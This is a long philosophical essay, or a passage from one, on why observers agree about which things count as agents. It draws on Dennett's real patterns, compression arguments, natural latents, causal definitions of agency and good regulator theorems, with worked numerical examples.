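Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. He prints six frames of 900 dots each. A program made them by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with some random errors. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are only a few errors, sending "ten black, ten white, repeated, with these exceptions" takes far fewer bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a random series as one that has no description appreciably shorter than the series itself. Building on this definition, Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data.

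If each dot is wrong with probability p, listing the exceptions takes on average about

900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Describing the stripes takes a few bits, and listing the exceptions takes about 73 more when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 when 25% are. At 50%, the exceptions take all 900 bits and there is no pattern left. So a description can be wrong about a quarter of the dots and still be useful. Similarly, a description of a dog in terms of goals can remain useful despite a fair number of exceptions, such as when the dog forgets a bone or gets distracted by a squirrel.

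A pattern can be real by this test even if nobody can find it. Dennett notes that if someone rewrote one of the noisier frames as a string of hexadecimal digits, readers would struggle to tell it from a random string, even though the data would be the same. Finding a pattern also depends on what the observer knows. Expert chess players remember positions from real games far better than random arrangements of the same pieces, while novices find both equally hard. Real patterns will therefore produce agreement only among observers who can find the same ones.

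Observers don't have to agree about what produces the pattern. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a matching pattern of structures. Dennett thinks this is possible but unproven, and illustrates the alternative with another set of frames. A program made these from blurred bands by repeatedly picking three dots in a column and giving all three the majority colour. The result looks much like the first set, although no step specified stripes with sharp edges. Similarly, two people can agree that a dog is looking for its bone without knowing anything about what is in its head.

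### A glider crossing a grid

Dennett's main example comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. An observer who knows this rule and the present state of the grid can predict every later state.

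One arrangement of five cells, the glider, returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell further down and one further to the right:

```
Time 0    Time 1    Time 2    Time 3    Time 4
.O..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..O.      O.O.      ..O.      .O..      ..O.
OOO.      .OO.      O.O.      ..OO      ...O
....      .O..      .OO.      .OO.      .OOO
```

The rule can be stated without mentioning gliders, or even movement, since the cells stay where they are. But knowing about gliders makes some histories of the grid very easy to describe. Suppose a lone glider travels for 40 generations across a 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges join, so it never hits a wall. Its position is one of 10,000, which takes 14 bits to specify. Its direction and its phase in its cycle each have four possibilities, so each takes another 2 bits.

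| What the observer knows | What the observer has to list | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the grid | Every cell in all 40 generations | 400,000 |
| The rule | Every cell in the first generation | 10,000 |
| The rule, and that everything outside one 3-by-3 block is off | The position of the block and the state of its nine cells | 23 |
| The rule and the glider's shape | The glider's position, direction and phase | 18 |

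A description of 18 bits instead of 400,000 easily passes Dennett's test. But most of the saving comes from the rule, which the Martians would also know. Once they had noticed that all the activity was in one small block, knowing the glider's shape would save them only 5 bits.

Describing the cells as a glider saves far more computation than bits. An observer who has only the rule may have to update 10,000 cells at every tick, or 400,000 updates in all, while someone who knows about gliders only has to move this one ten cells diagonally. Dennett's definition is only about the length of a description, but his examples rely just as much on how easy the description is to use.

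The saving in work becomes enormous for larger objects. Someone could in principle build a computer out of gliders and similar objects and program it to play chess against itself. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, or about 10¹⁸ updates. An observer who realised what the machine was doing could look for White's best move instead. That prediction would be riskier, because the program might play badly or stray debris might damage the machine. As with a dog and its neurons, people prefer to describe the machine in terms of goals partly because none of them can do the longer calculation.

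### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett concedes that two observers can pick out different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, and allows for this when he chooses his odds. Brown uses a complicated pattern that predicts some of the exceptions Jones treats as noise. Brown can claim his pattern is more real, but Jones works out his bets quickly, makes more of them and gets just as rich. Which pattern is better depends on how much calculation an observer can do and how much harm a mistake does.

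The same can happen when Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly match, but they sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. If one of them gets this wrong, he can count it among the errors he had allowed for, as the other did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. If neither predicts better over the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. He rejects the philosopher Donald Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, because changing scales never changes a forecast, while Jones and Brown make different predictions.

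Their success does limit how often they can disagree. Suppose they make the same series of yes-or-no predictions, and Jones is wrong in a share j of cases and Brown in a share b. Whenever their predictions differ, one of them must be wrong, so they can differ in at most a share j + b of cases. If each is right 95% of the time, they make the same prediction at least 90% of the time. This limit applies only to their predictions. Dennett also describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors.

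Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella thinks, but neither doubts that she is an agent. But the concession can also apply to whether something is an agent. An engineer who predicts a thermostat from its metal strip and a neighbour who predicts it from its goal use different patterns, and both predict it well. Nobody has a mechanical alternative that works for dogs. Dennett's view therefore leaves plenty of room for disagreement about whether thermostats are agents and very little about whether dogs are, which is roughly what one would expect to find in people's answers.

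In his 1981 paper, Dennett called the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. He borrowed an analogy with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. A thermostat is like a very short message. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what its "beliefs" would be about. A person does so many different things that most rival interpretations fail to fit some of them. But some rivals, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's interpretation with every desire reversed, fit any amount of behaviour.

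### Heat, oranges and colour

If goals are real patterns, agency may be objective. The commenter on *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* who raised the examples of heat and oranges thinks so, and contrasts heat with the sensation "hot". A room may feel hot to someone coming in from the snow and cool to someone leaving a sauna, but its heat is the same for both. The commenter thinks disagreements about agents resemble old disagreements about heat, which arose because people didn't yet understand it. They expect "agency" to turn out to be several properties, only some of which borderline cases have.

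The example of heat shows that disagreement doesn't make something subjective, but it gives less support to the claim that agency is objective. Physicists can measure heat without asking how anyone feels, and there is no comparable instrument for agency. The reader suggests that agents take order from their surroundings and use it for the order they care about. A candle flame also takes order from its surroundings, and excluding it because it doesn't care about anything relies on the idea of agency that the definition was meant to explain. Another reader proposes a more precise category of things that measure something, compare the result with a set point and act on the difference. An engineer could test for that, but every thermostat would clearly pass, whereas people hesitate over whether a thermostat is an agent.

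The reader thinks agency would survive full knowledge, just as an orange doesn't disappear when somebody learns the position of every atom in it. This is close to Dennett's claim about the Martians. Someone with that knowledge might stop using the concept of agency, but the facts that made it useful would remain.

A third reader compares agency to colour. Colour is subjective, but people's biology and environment lead them to agree on it. Most people have three types of colour receptor in their eyes. A mixture of red and green light on a screen can look the same yellow to them as light of a single wavelength, although the two are physically different. An animal with other receptors might tell them apart. We therefore learn more about people's eyes than about the light when they agree that both are yellow. If agency is like yellow, people agree on which things are agents because people are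 alike, and Martians might sort things differently. Colour still depends partly on the world, though, which is why people can use it to pick ripe tomatoes.

Agreement alone cannot settle which comparison is right, because observers as similar as human beings might agree either way. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett considers a related suggestion that he thinks the philosopher Richard Rorty might make, that talk of beliefs only seems to work because its users encourage one another. Dennett replies that astrologers agree among themselves too, but while people have got rich by selling astrology, nobody has done so by betting on the patterns astrologers see. People bet successfully on one another's beliefs and desires all the time, for example whenever they arrange to meet. This reply seems right, and it means the case for objectivity rests on successful prediction rather than agreement.

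Another reader of Wentworth's post is sympathetic to Immanuel Kant's view that people can't help perceiving the world through certain categories, but thinks people can improve them, as Einstein did when he moved from space and time to spacetime. If "agent" is one of these categories, the agreement comes from the observers. Dennett similarly argues that his Martians could not lack the concepts of belief and desire, because beings that observe, predict and communicate must see themselves as having both. This could explain why all observers have the concept of an agent. It wouldn't explain why the concept helps to predict dogs but is useless for lecterns, which must have something to do with the things themselves.

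"Poisonous" may be a better comparison than any of these. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, so whether something is poisonous depends on what eats it. Whether a food is poisonous to a particular animal is still a fact, and the animal can be wrong about it. The success of the intentional stance, which Dennett insists is objective, is relative in the same way to an observer's abilities, aims and reference frame. People agree that toadstools are poisonous partly because of what toadstools contain and partly because human livers are alike. Similarly, they agree that dogs are agents partly because of what dogs do and partly because people are similar observers.

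Hard cases do not undermine such facts either. McCarthy argues in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, so it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every conceivable situation.

### Is a short description enough?

By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, point out that we can know that data are compressible without knowing which patterns they contain. Several overlapping descriptions might each shorten the data by using the same regularity. James Ladyman and Don Ross, who developed Dennett's idea in a 2007 book, therefore also require that a real pattern not be redundant, which means roughly that our description of the world would be incomplete without it.

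Suñé and Martínez argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition fails to enforce this requirement, and propose one of their own based on conditional complexity. Let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that prints a string S, and K(S | T) the length when the program can also consult another string, T. The information that T carries about S is then:

I(S : T) = K(S) − K(S | T)

The glider shows why redundancy could be a problem for agents. If a program already has the rule and the first generation, it can print all 40 generations without using the glider's shape. Similarly, in a world with exact laws, a program that had the laws and the position of every particle could print everything a dog does, and adding "it wants the bone" would not make the program shorter. Goals are redundant for an observer with that much information, but no human has it.

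Description length also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, A and B, there is a constant c such that:

|K_A(S) − K_B(S)| ≤ c

This holds because a program can include a translator from one language to the other. Suñé and Martínez follow other writers in thinking that a simple enough choice of machine makes this bias negligible. It probably is negligible for a long record of behaviour, but when the savings are small, such as the 5 bits from knowing the glider's shape, two observers with different languages could easily disagree about whether a pattern helps.

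In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) makes a more radical objection. Any data set can be written as the sum of a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Measurements of sea height, for example, contain a bulge that puts the surface about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. They also contain broad hills and valleys, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka. Locally, the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is about 20 centimetres higher than the Atlantic end. Oceanographers explain the bulge by the Earth's rotation, the hills and valleys by uneven gravity, and the local differences by factors such as tides, currents and wind. McAllister argues that no available test separates patterns that reflect structures in the world from patterns that don't, so if any pattern is real, all of them are.

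Dennett could reply that most of these divisions don't shorten the description. Subtracting an arbitrary string from the data usually leaves a remainder that is just as hard to describe, and the string must be described too. Large reductions are also rare. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by 11 bits or more, because there are too few programs that short. But this reply rules out only the useless patterns. The sea still has several useful ones, and a dog presumably does too, since its behaviour shows habits, reflexes and daily rhythms as well as goals.

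If behaviour contains many useful patterns, their existence can't explain why people all choose the one about goals, even if McAllister is wrong about what should be called "real". Part of the explanation must be that this pattern is unusually easy for people to find, or unusually helpful for what they want to do.

Millhouse's proposal in *Really Real Patterns* would at least reduce the number of candidates. It counts a pattern as well established if a short program can interpret a physical system as having that pattern. With a suitable codebook, someone could read the vibrations of a stone as a game of chess, but the codebook would have to contain the whole game. Interpreting a chess computer takes only a short key that matches its states to pieces and squares. Observers with very different habits therefore have a common reason not to interpret stones as chess players.

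One can accept the mathematics of compression without being a realist. In *Reality as simplicity*, Ruffini (2009) starts from the premise that the brain has access only to information, and concludes that everything we call reality is a mental construct derived from the search for simplicity in data. He and Dennett could still agree about which descriptions are short, and so about which things people will treat as agents. To explain why people agree on which things are agents, we need only assume that similar short descriptions are available to everyone, whatever we decide to call real.

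Agreement also requires people to find these patterns. Gładziejewski (2025) argues in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that learning about the world consists of extracting real patterns from what the senses provide, and connects data compression with theories of the brain as a predictor. If that is correct, people with similar senses who live among similar animals should learn similar patterns. But learners who predict dogs' behaviour equally well could still disagree about which things are agents, like the two observers on the grid whose forecasts never differed.

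## Mathematical conditions for observers to share a concept

Observers can make the same predictions and still have different concepts, as the two observers on the grid do. More generally, two theories can agree on every testable prediction yet describe the world in completely different terms, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

In practice, people's concepts seem to match rather well. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn words from a handful of examples. A 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, includes a rough calculation of how surprising this is. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and each either shows an apple or doesn't. A learner with no idea in advance which images belong together would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to work out what "apple" means. A baby needs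 one or two, so it must have mostly formed the concept before it hears the word.

Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee a match between two observers' concepts.

### Mediation and redundancy

They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model contains a latent variable, Λ, which the observer never sees but uses to explain the observations. For a series of die rolls, Λ might be how the die is weighted. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but may explain them with quite different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent variable could work out the value of hers.

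A latent variable *mediates* between the observations if, for someone who already knows its value, seeing one observation is no help in predicting the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The weighting of a die does this. Early rolls help us predict later ones only because they show how the die is weighted.

A latent variable is *redundant* if each observation is enough by itself to work out its value. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows the colour. Real cases are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small amount of uncertainty, ε:

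H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains after the observation. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain.

A natural latent is a latent variable that both mediates and is redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature is redundant because we can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas. It mediates between distant portions because, once we know it, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one are practically no help in predicting those in another.

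### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observations and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. The intuition is that the mediator must contain all the information the observations share, and a redundant variable contains only shared information.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything we compute from X₁ alone is independent of anything we compute from X₂ alone. But we can compute Λ′ from either, and the two results always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if both are constant, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

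If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains has a limit:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med measures, in bits, how far the observations are from being independent given Λ, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ′ after seeing one observation.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority side in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty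 about the majority side, on average.

This gives Alice her guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latent variable to mediate between the observations, since it is supposed to explain how they are connected. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it. If Bob's is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, and they differ only in how their values are labelled.

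Natural latents are also the only latent variables with this guarantee. Suppose Bob uses the first observation, X₁, as his latent variable. It mediates trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must be enough to determine her variable. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must be enough as well, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

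Some observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two neighbours each leave a light on half the nights, and their lights match on three nights out of four. The lights are correlated, so a natural latent would have to account for the correlation. But every combination of on and off sometimes occurs, so only trivial facts can be worked out with certainty from each light separately. An exact natural latent exists only if the observations share some quantity exactly and are independent given that quantity.

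How the observers divide up what they see also matters. A single roll of a die reveals very little about its weighting, but two batches of 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. The weighting is therefore a good approximate natural latent for two batches of 500 rolls, but not for two single rolls.

### An animal with two foods

The following application to agents is an illustration, not one of Wentworth and Lorell's results. An animal lives between a patch of berries and a clump of hazel trees. It either always seeks berries or always seeks nuts, and observers initially think the two are equally likely. The observations are the paths it takes on Monday and Tuesday. We assume that only its goal connects the two paths, so the goal mediates between them.

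Assume also that anyone who sees either path can name the goal with an error rate of 1%. With two possible goals, the uncertainty that remains is at most

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

compared with 1 bit before seeing anything. By the theorem, any variable that Bob uses to explain the connection between the paths leaves at most twice this, or 0.162 bits, of uncertainty about the goal.

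In this simple case, we can also limit the error in working out the goal from Bob's variable. Suppose Alice guesses the goal from Monday's path and a friend guesses it from Tuesday's. Each is wrong 1% of the time, so their guesses differ at most 2% of the time. Given the value of Bob's variable, the two guesses are independent, and independent guesses can match this often only if they are almost always predictable. Someone who knows that value could therefore predict Alice's guess with at most 2% error. Since Alice is wrong 1% of the time, they could name the goal with at most 3% error.

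| Error rate from one path | Most uncertainty after one path (bits) | Most uncertainty given Bob's variable (bits) | Most errors given Bob's variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.162 | 3% |
| 5% | 0.286 | 0.573 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.938 | 30% |

Bob might explain the animal's paths without using goals, by a hormone that draws it towards one smell or the other. The theorem still applies, so his hormone variable must contain the information that Alice calls the goal. But he might not call the animal an agent, because the theorem guarantees only that he has the variable.

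If some of these animals had a lasting injury, the goal would no longer mediate between Monday's path and Tuesday's. Suppose half of them have a lame leg, whichever food they seek, and the limp shows in every path. If the goal still mediated, an animal with a given goal would limp on both days with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The true probability is 1/2, because an animal that limps on Monday also limps on Tuesday. Someone who knows the goal can still learn about Tuesday's path from Monday's, so the goal is no longer a natural latent.

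Alice can fix this with a latent variable that covers both the goal and the leg. Each path reveals both, and nothing else connects the paths, so the combination is a natural latent. But a real animal also has a size, a gait and a favourite place to drink. The natural latent would then be all the animal's lasting traits that show in its paths, and nothing in the mathematics singles out the goal.

Stones have natural latents as well. Suppose some stones veer left whenever they roll down a smooth slope and others veer right, depending on their shape. Either of two rolls of the same stone reveals which kind it is, and the rolls are otherwise independent. Observers would therefore share a concept of left-veering and right-veering stones, but they wouldn't think the stones were agents. To explain agreement about agents, we also need to know what makes a latent variable a goal.

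### What the theorems assume

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the two observations, though they may disagree about other things. Merging of opinions may explain how they came to agree. The theorems also require each observer's latent variable to account for the whole connection between the observations, so they don't cover someone who has noticed that the animal goes the same way every day but has no explanation for it.

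Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide up what they see. In the example, they must agree on which animal they are watching, where its body ends and where one day's path stops. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. So Alice and Bob must already agree to some extent on the reference frame before the theorems can be used to establish agreement about anything else.

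Nobody has proved that agency is a natural latent. In the 2022 interview, Wentworth calls an agent an abstraction and says that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings is a boundary of that abstraction. He expects agency to turn out to be a clean mathematical concept, much as information did after Claude Shannon's work. But he also says that his mathematics does not yet address agents directly, and the examples in the 2025 paper are things like gases, dice and coins.

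Wentworth's example of the gap is the bacterium *E. coli*. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe it as gathering information and making decisions, but their mathematical models contain only chemistry and feedback loops. According to Wentworth, biologists have no way to derive the goals from the chemistry. If so, they agree on a description that none of them can yet justify mathematically.

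Wentworth and Lorell suggest why different observers might settle on natural latents where these exist. A natural latent contains no more information than it needs to mediate, which suits an observer with limited memory who has to predict one thing from another. It also contains everything that each observation reveals by itself, which suits an observer who can't rely on any single observation. Wentworth and Lorell expect observers to converge, but have not proved that they will.

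### Different senses and different goals

Martín Soto, another AI safety researcher, suggested to Wentworth that natural concepts depend on what an observer cares about. Pressure is a useful description of a gas for people who want to know whether a tyre will burst, but it would seem to be no help to an observer who cared only about where one particular molecule was.

Wentworth replied that observers are less free to choose what they track. Gas molecules collide chaotically, so an observer without extremely precise measurements can't predict where a particular molecule will be much later any better than someone who knows only the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. An observer can ignore some of this information, but can't get more by caring about something else.

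Soto pointed out that the answer now depends on the observer's senses, since an observer with different sense organs could distinguish different states of the gas and might need a different summary. Wentworth agreed. Soto then asked why an AI system with a strange goal, such as one about tiny patterns of molecules, would not form concepts that people lack. Wentworth answered that some goals give an observer reason to learn many concepts. He compared this to a game in which the players find out late how to win, so they have to prepare for many possibilities. An observer like this can also learn new concepts as it needs them. For example, people cannot see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera.

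I think Soto's point helps predict where people will disagree about which things are agents, and Wentworth's reply shows how they could still come to understand each other. But people who can learn a concept may not use it unprompted. Someone may be able to understand how an engineer describes a thermostat and still never describe one that way. Soto thinks that agency depends on the observer, but that observers who have learned enough might agree on it in practice.

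Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, criticised Wentworth's programme before the 2025 theorems came out. He thought Wentworth's technical results were weaker than his descriptions of them. But he shared the hope that concepts such as "tree" and "window" might be a little like the energy of a gas. Anyone who knows a gas's initial state only roughly, however intelligent they are, has to rely on its energy to predict a molecule's speed much later.

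Soares objected that an earlier theorem needed infinitely many variables, whereas the world contains only finitely many windows. The 2025 theorems avoid this problem because they work for two observations and have explicit limits on the error. He also objected that a related theorem assumed that a short summary of the evidence exists, when the important thing was to explain why such summaries exist. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap. The 2025 paper narrows it by identifying when an exact natural latent exists, but nobody has shown that the behaviour of dogs meets even the approximate conditions.

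Soares also suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions. Which ones a mind pays attention to would then depend on its construction, training and aims. He may be right, since the lame animal's leg is as good a candidate for a natural abstraction as its goal. If so, people's agreement about agents would depend partly on similarities between people, even if every concept involved were perfectly natural.

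### A causal test for agents

Moving the food would help to show whether a path comes from a goal or from a limp or lopsided shape. If someone swapped the berries and the nuts, a limping animal that wanted berries would learn to take a different path, but it would still limp, and a lopsided stone would still veer the same way. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formal definition, proposing that agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently.

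Their examples are a company that sets a price and a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. The company would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it blocks the pipe only by accident. Kenton and colleagues argue that the test of Orseau and colleagues could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. To apply the causal test, an observer has to carry out, or at least imagine, experiments.

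They illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), and its choice affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U):

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

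pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter can now change p and q, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about each change.

| Chance of going the chosen way (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
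| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the third row, which is the most informative, the cheese is usually on the right, but the ice usually carries the mouse the opposite way from the one it chooses. A mouse that wants the cheese should therefore choose left. A mouse that likes the right-hand side, or always heads towards the smell of cheese, would choose right.

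Two further experiments show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter instead stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to where the cheese is, so it made its earlier adjustments for their effects. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm uses results like these to label D a decision and U what the decision serves.

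Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right labels under certain assumptions. One is that agents always make the best choice after every change, which we shouldn't expect of a mouse. Another in effect rules out two agents with the same goal. If a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, the algorithm treats their decisions as those of one agent, while most people would presumably count two.

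By this test, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on when the room got cold even if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Similarly, an AI program that has finished learning and no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

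This could explain why people hesitate over thermostats and not over dogs. A dog can learn for itself that the gate now opens the other way, so an observer who watches only the dog and one who also considers its origins should agree about it, whereas they disagree about a thermostat. This explanation is speculative, because Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition and did not study how people decide. But the studies of infants' reactions after experimenters swapped two toys suggest that infants are sensitive to something similar.

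### How the verdict depends on the variables

Kenton and colleagues also show that different choices of variables can lead to different labels. A designer draws a blueprint (B) for a thermometer, a workshop builds the thermometer (T), and its readings are then correct or incorrect (C). Three people model this, each with a different set of variables.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as a decision | What the decision serves |
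|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people started measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. A modeller who has left out the blueprint sees only that the workshop would produce a different thermometer, so the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision. This doesn't contradict the model that includes the blueprint, because the second step in that model is how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers, which stays the same, rather than which thermometer gets built, which changes.

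Abel and colleagues, who rely on this work, say that in some cases modellers will find an agent with one plausible choice of variables and none with another. In the thermometer example, all three modellers find a decision and disagree only about where it is and what it is for, so the example does not quite show this. The thermostat is a better example, because whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the model includes its designers.

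Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but Kenton and colleagues offer advice that narrows them. The variables should represent things the modeller cares about, and the modeller should know how to measure and change each one. One variable's value should never rule out a value of another by definition. This still leaves a lot of freedom, but two people who choose the same variables and run the same experiments should get the same answer. The test therefore reduces much of the disagreement about agents to disagreement about which variables to include.

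### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

The causal test is about goals, but an agent also uses information about its surroundings. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system, but their theorem proved this only for regulators that are no more complex than necessary. Researchers have built simple robots that perform tasks well without any apparent model of their surroundings.

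Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different version, in which the model comes partly from the observer. The observer first chooses which combinations of the system's state and the environment's state count as good. A good regulator is a system for which there is some set R of good combinations with the property that, once inside R, the system and its environment never leave it. For each state x of the system, the observer can then attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

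ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

A thermostat is a simple example. It turns a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and changes nothing at 20. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. Starting at 19 with the heater on, the temperature goes 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on. The heater is on only when the room is at 19 or warming through 20, so an observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 while the heater is on. While it is off, the observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 20 or 21.

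These beliefs change sensibly with the evidence. If the heater is on and the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20, it should expect 20 or 21 after the next step. If the sensor reads 21, the heater goes off and the belief becomes "20 or 21", which is consistent with the reading. If the sensor reads 20, the heater stays on and the belief goes back to "19 or 20". A careful reasoner would be sure the room was at 20 in that case, but Virgo and colleagues allow the system to forget information it no longer needs.

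There is a proof that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that change consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof covers only systems that change in discrete steps and without randomness. It shows only that such an interpretation is available, and a simpler one may be more useful.

The result applies even to systems that people don't usually treat as agents, such as a doorstop. A doorstop keeps a door open, so an observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial because the doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change a great deal while interviewing witnesses and ruling out suspects. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is, which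 would be needed to explain why people treat detectives, but not doorstops, as agents.

The observer first has to choose the system's boundary, its goal and the set R. Virgo and colleagues think none of these choices is a property of the system alone, although, like Dennett, they regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real. They suggest that one could score the choices numerically or look for biological reasons to prefer some. For a living thing, the good states might be those in which it still exists. If people generally assume that animals are trying to stay alive, they would often choose similar goals for them without discussion, but there is no such obvious choice for a thermostat.

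Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object that this kind of result starts with a successful regulator and doesn't explain how one arises. They distinguish the variables an observer uses to summarise a system from those the system produces and uses to control its parts. *E. coli*, for example, responds to rising temperature by suppressing respiration genes, in anticipation of an oxygen shortage. The bacteria can evolve a weaker response if the relation between temperature and oxygen reverses. Horibe and Suzuki take this to show that the rule linking temperature to respiration is part of the bacterium's own organisation and not just an observer's description.

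If Horibe and Suzuki are right, observers who study the same bacterium have a common target, because the bacterium itself uses some of the summaries that describe it. But they don't prove that observers will find the same summaries, and they acknowledge that the summaries still have to be discovered. They also distinguish organisms, which generate their own goals, from artificial systems, whose goals come from outside. Observers could therefore also disagree about a machine that behaves just like an animal, since one may judge it by its behaviour and another by where its goals came from.

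## How language, teaching and culture align or divide observers

Two biologists may describe a bacterium the same way because of how it works, or because one taught the other. People learn most of their words from other people, including their words for agents. Perhaps what they have told each other is part of why they agree that dogs are agents and stones are not.

Social life could produce agreement about agency in two ways. People can adopt each other's labels, as a child does when told that the wind isn't really angry. They can also make themselves easier to describe in terms of goals, for example by saying what they will do and then doing it. Labels can spread for anything people talk about, but only something that responds to other people's expectations can make itself easier to describe in this way.

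### Why separate groups settled on "crab"

Copying easily explains why neighbours agree, but it less easily explains agreement between communities that never met. If each community settled on its labels by chance, their labels should differ. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) tested whether they do in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*.

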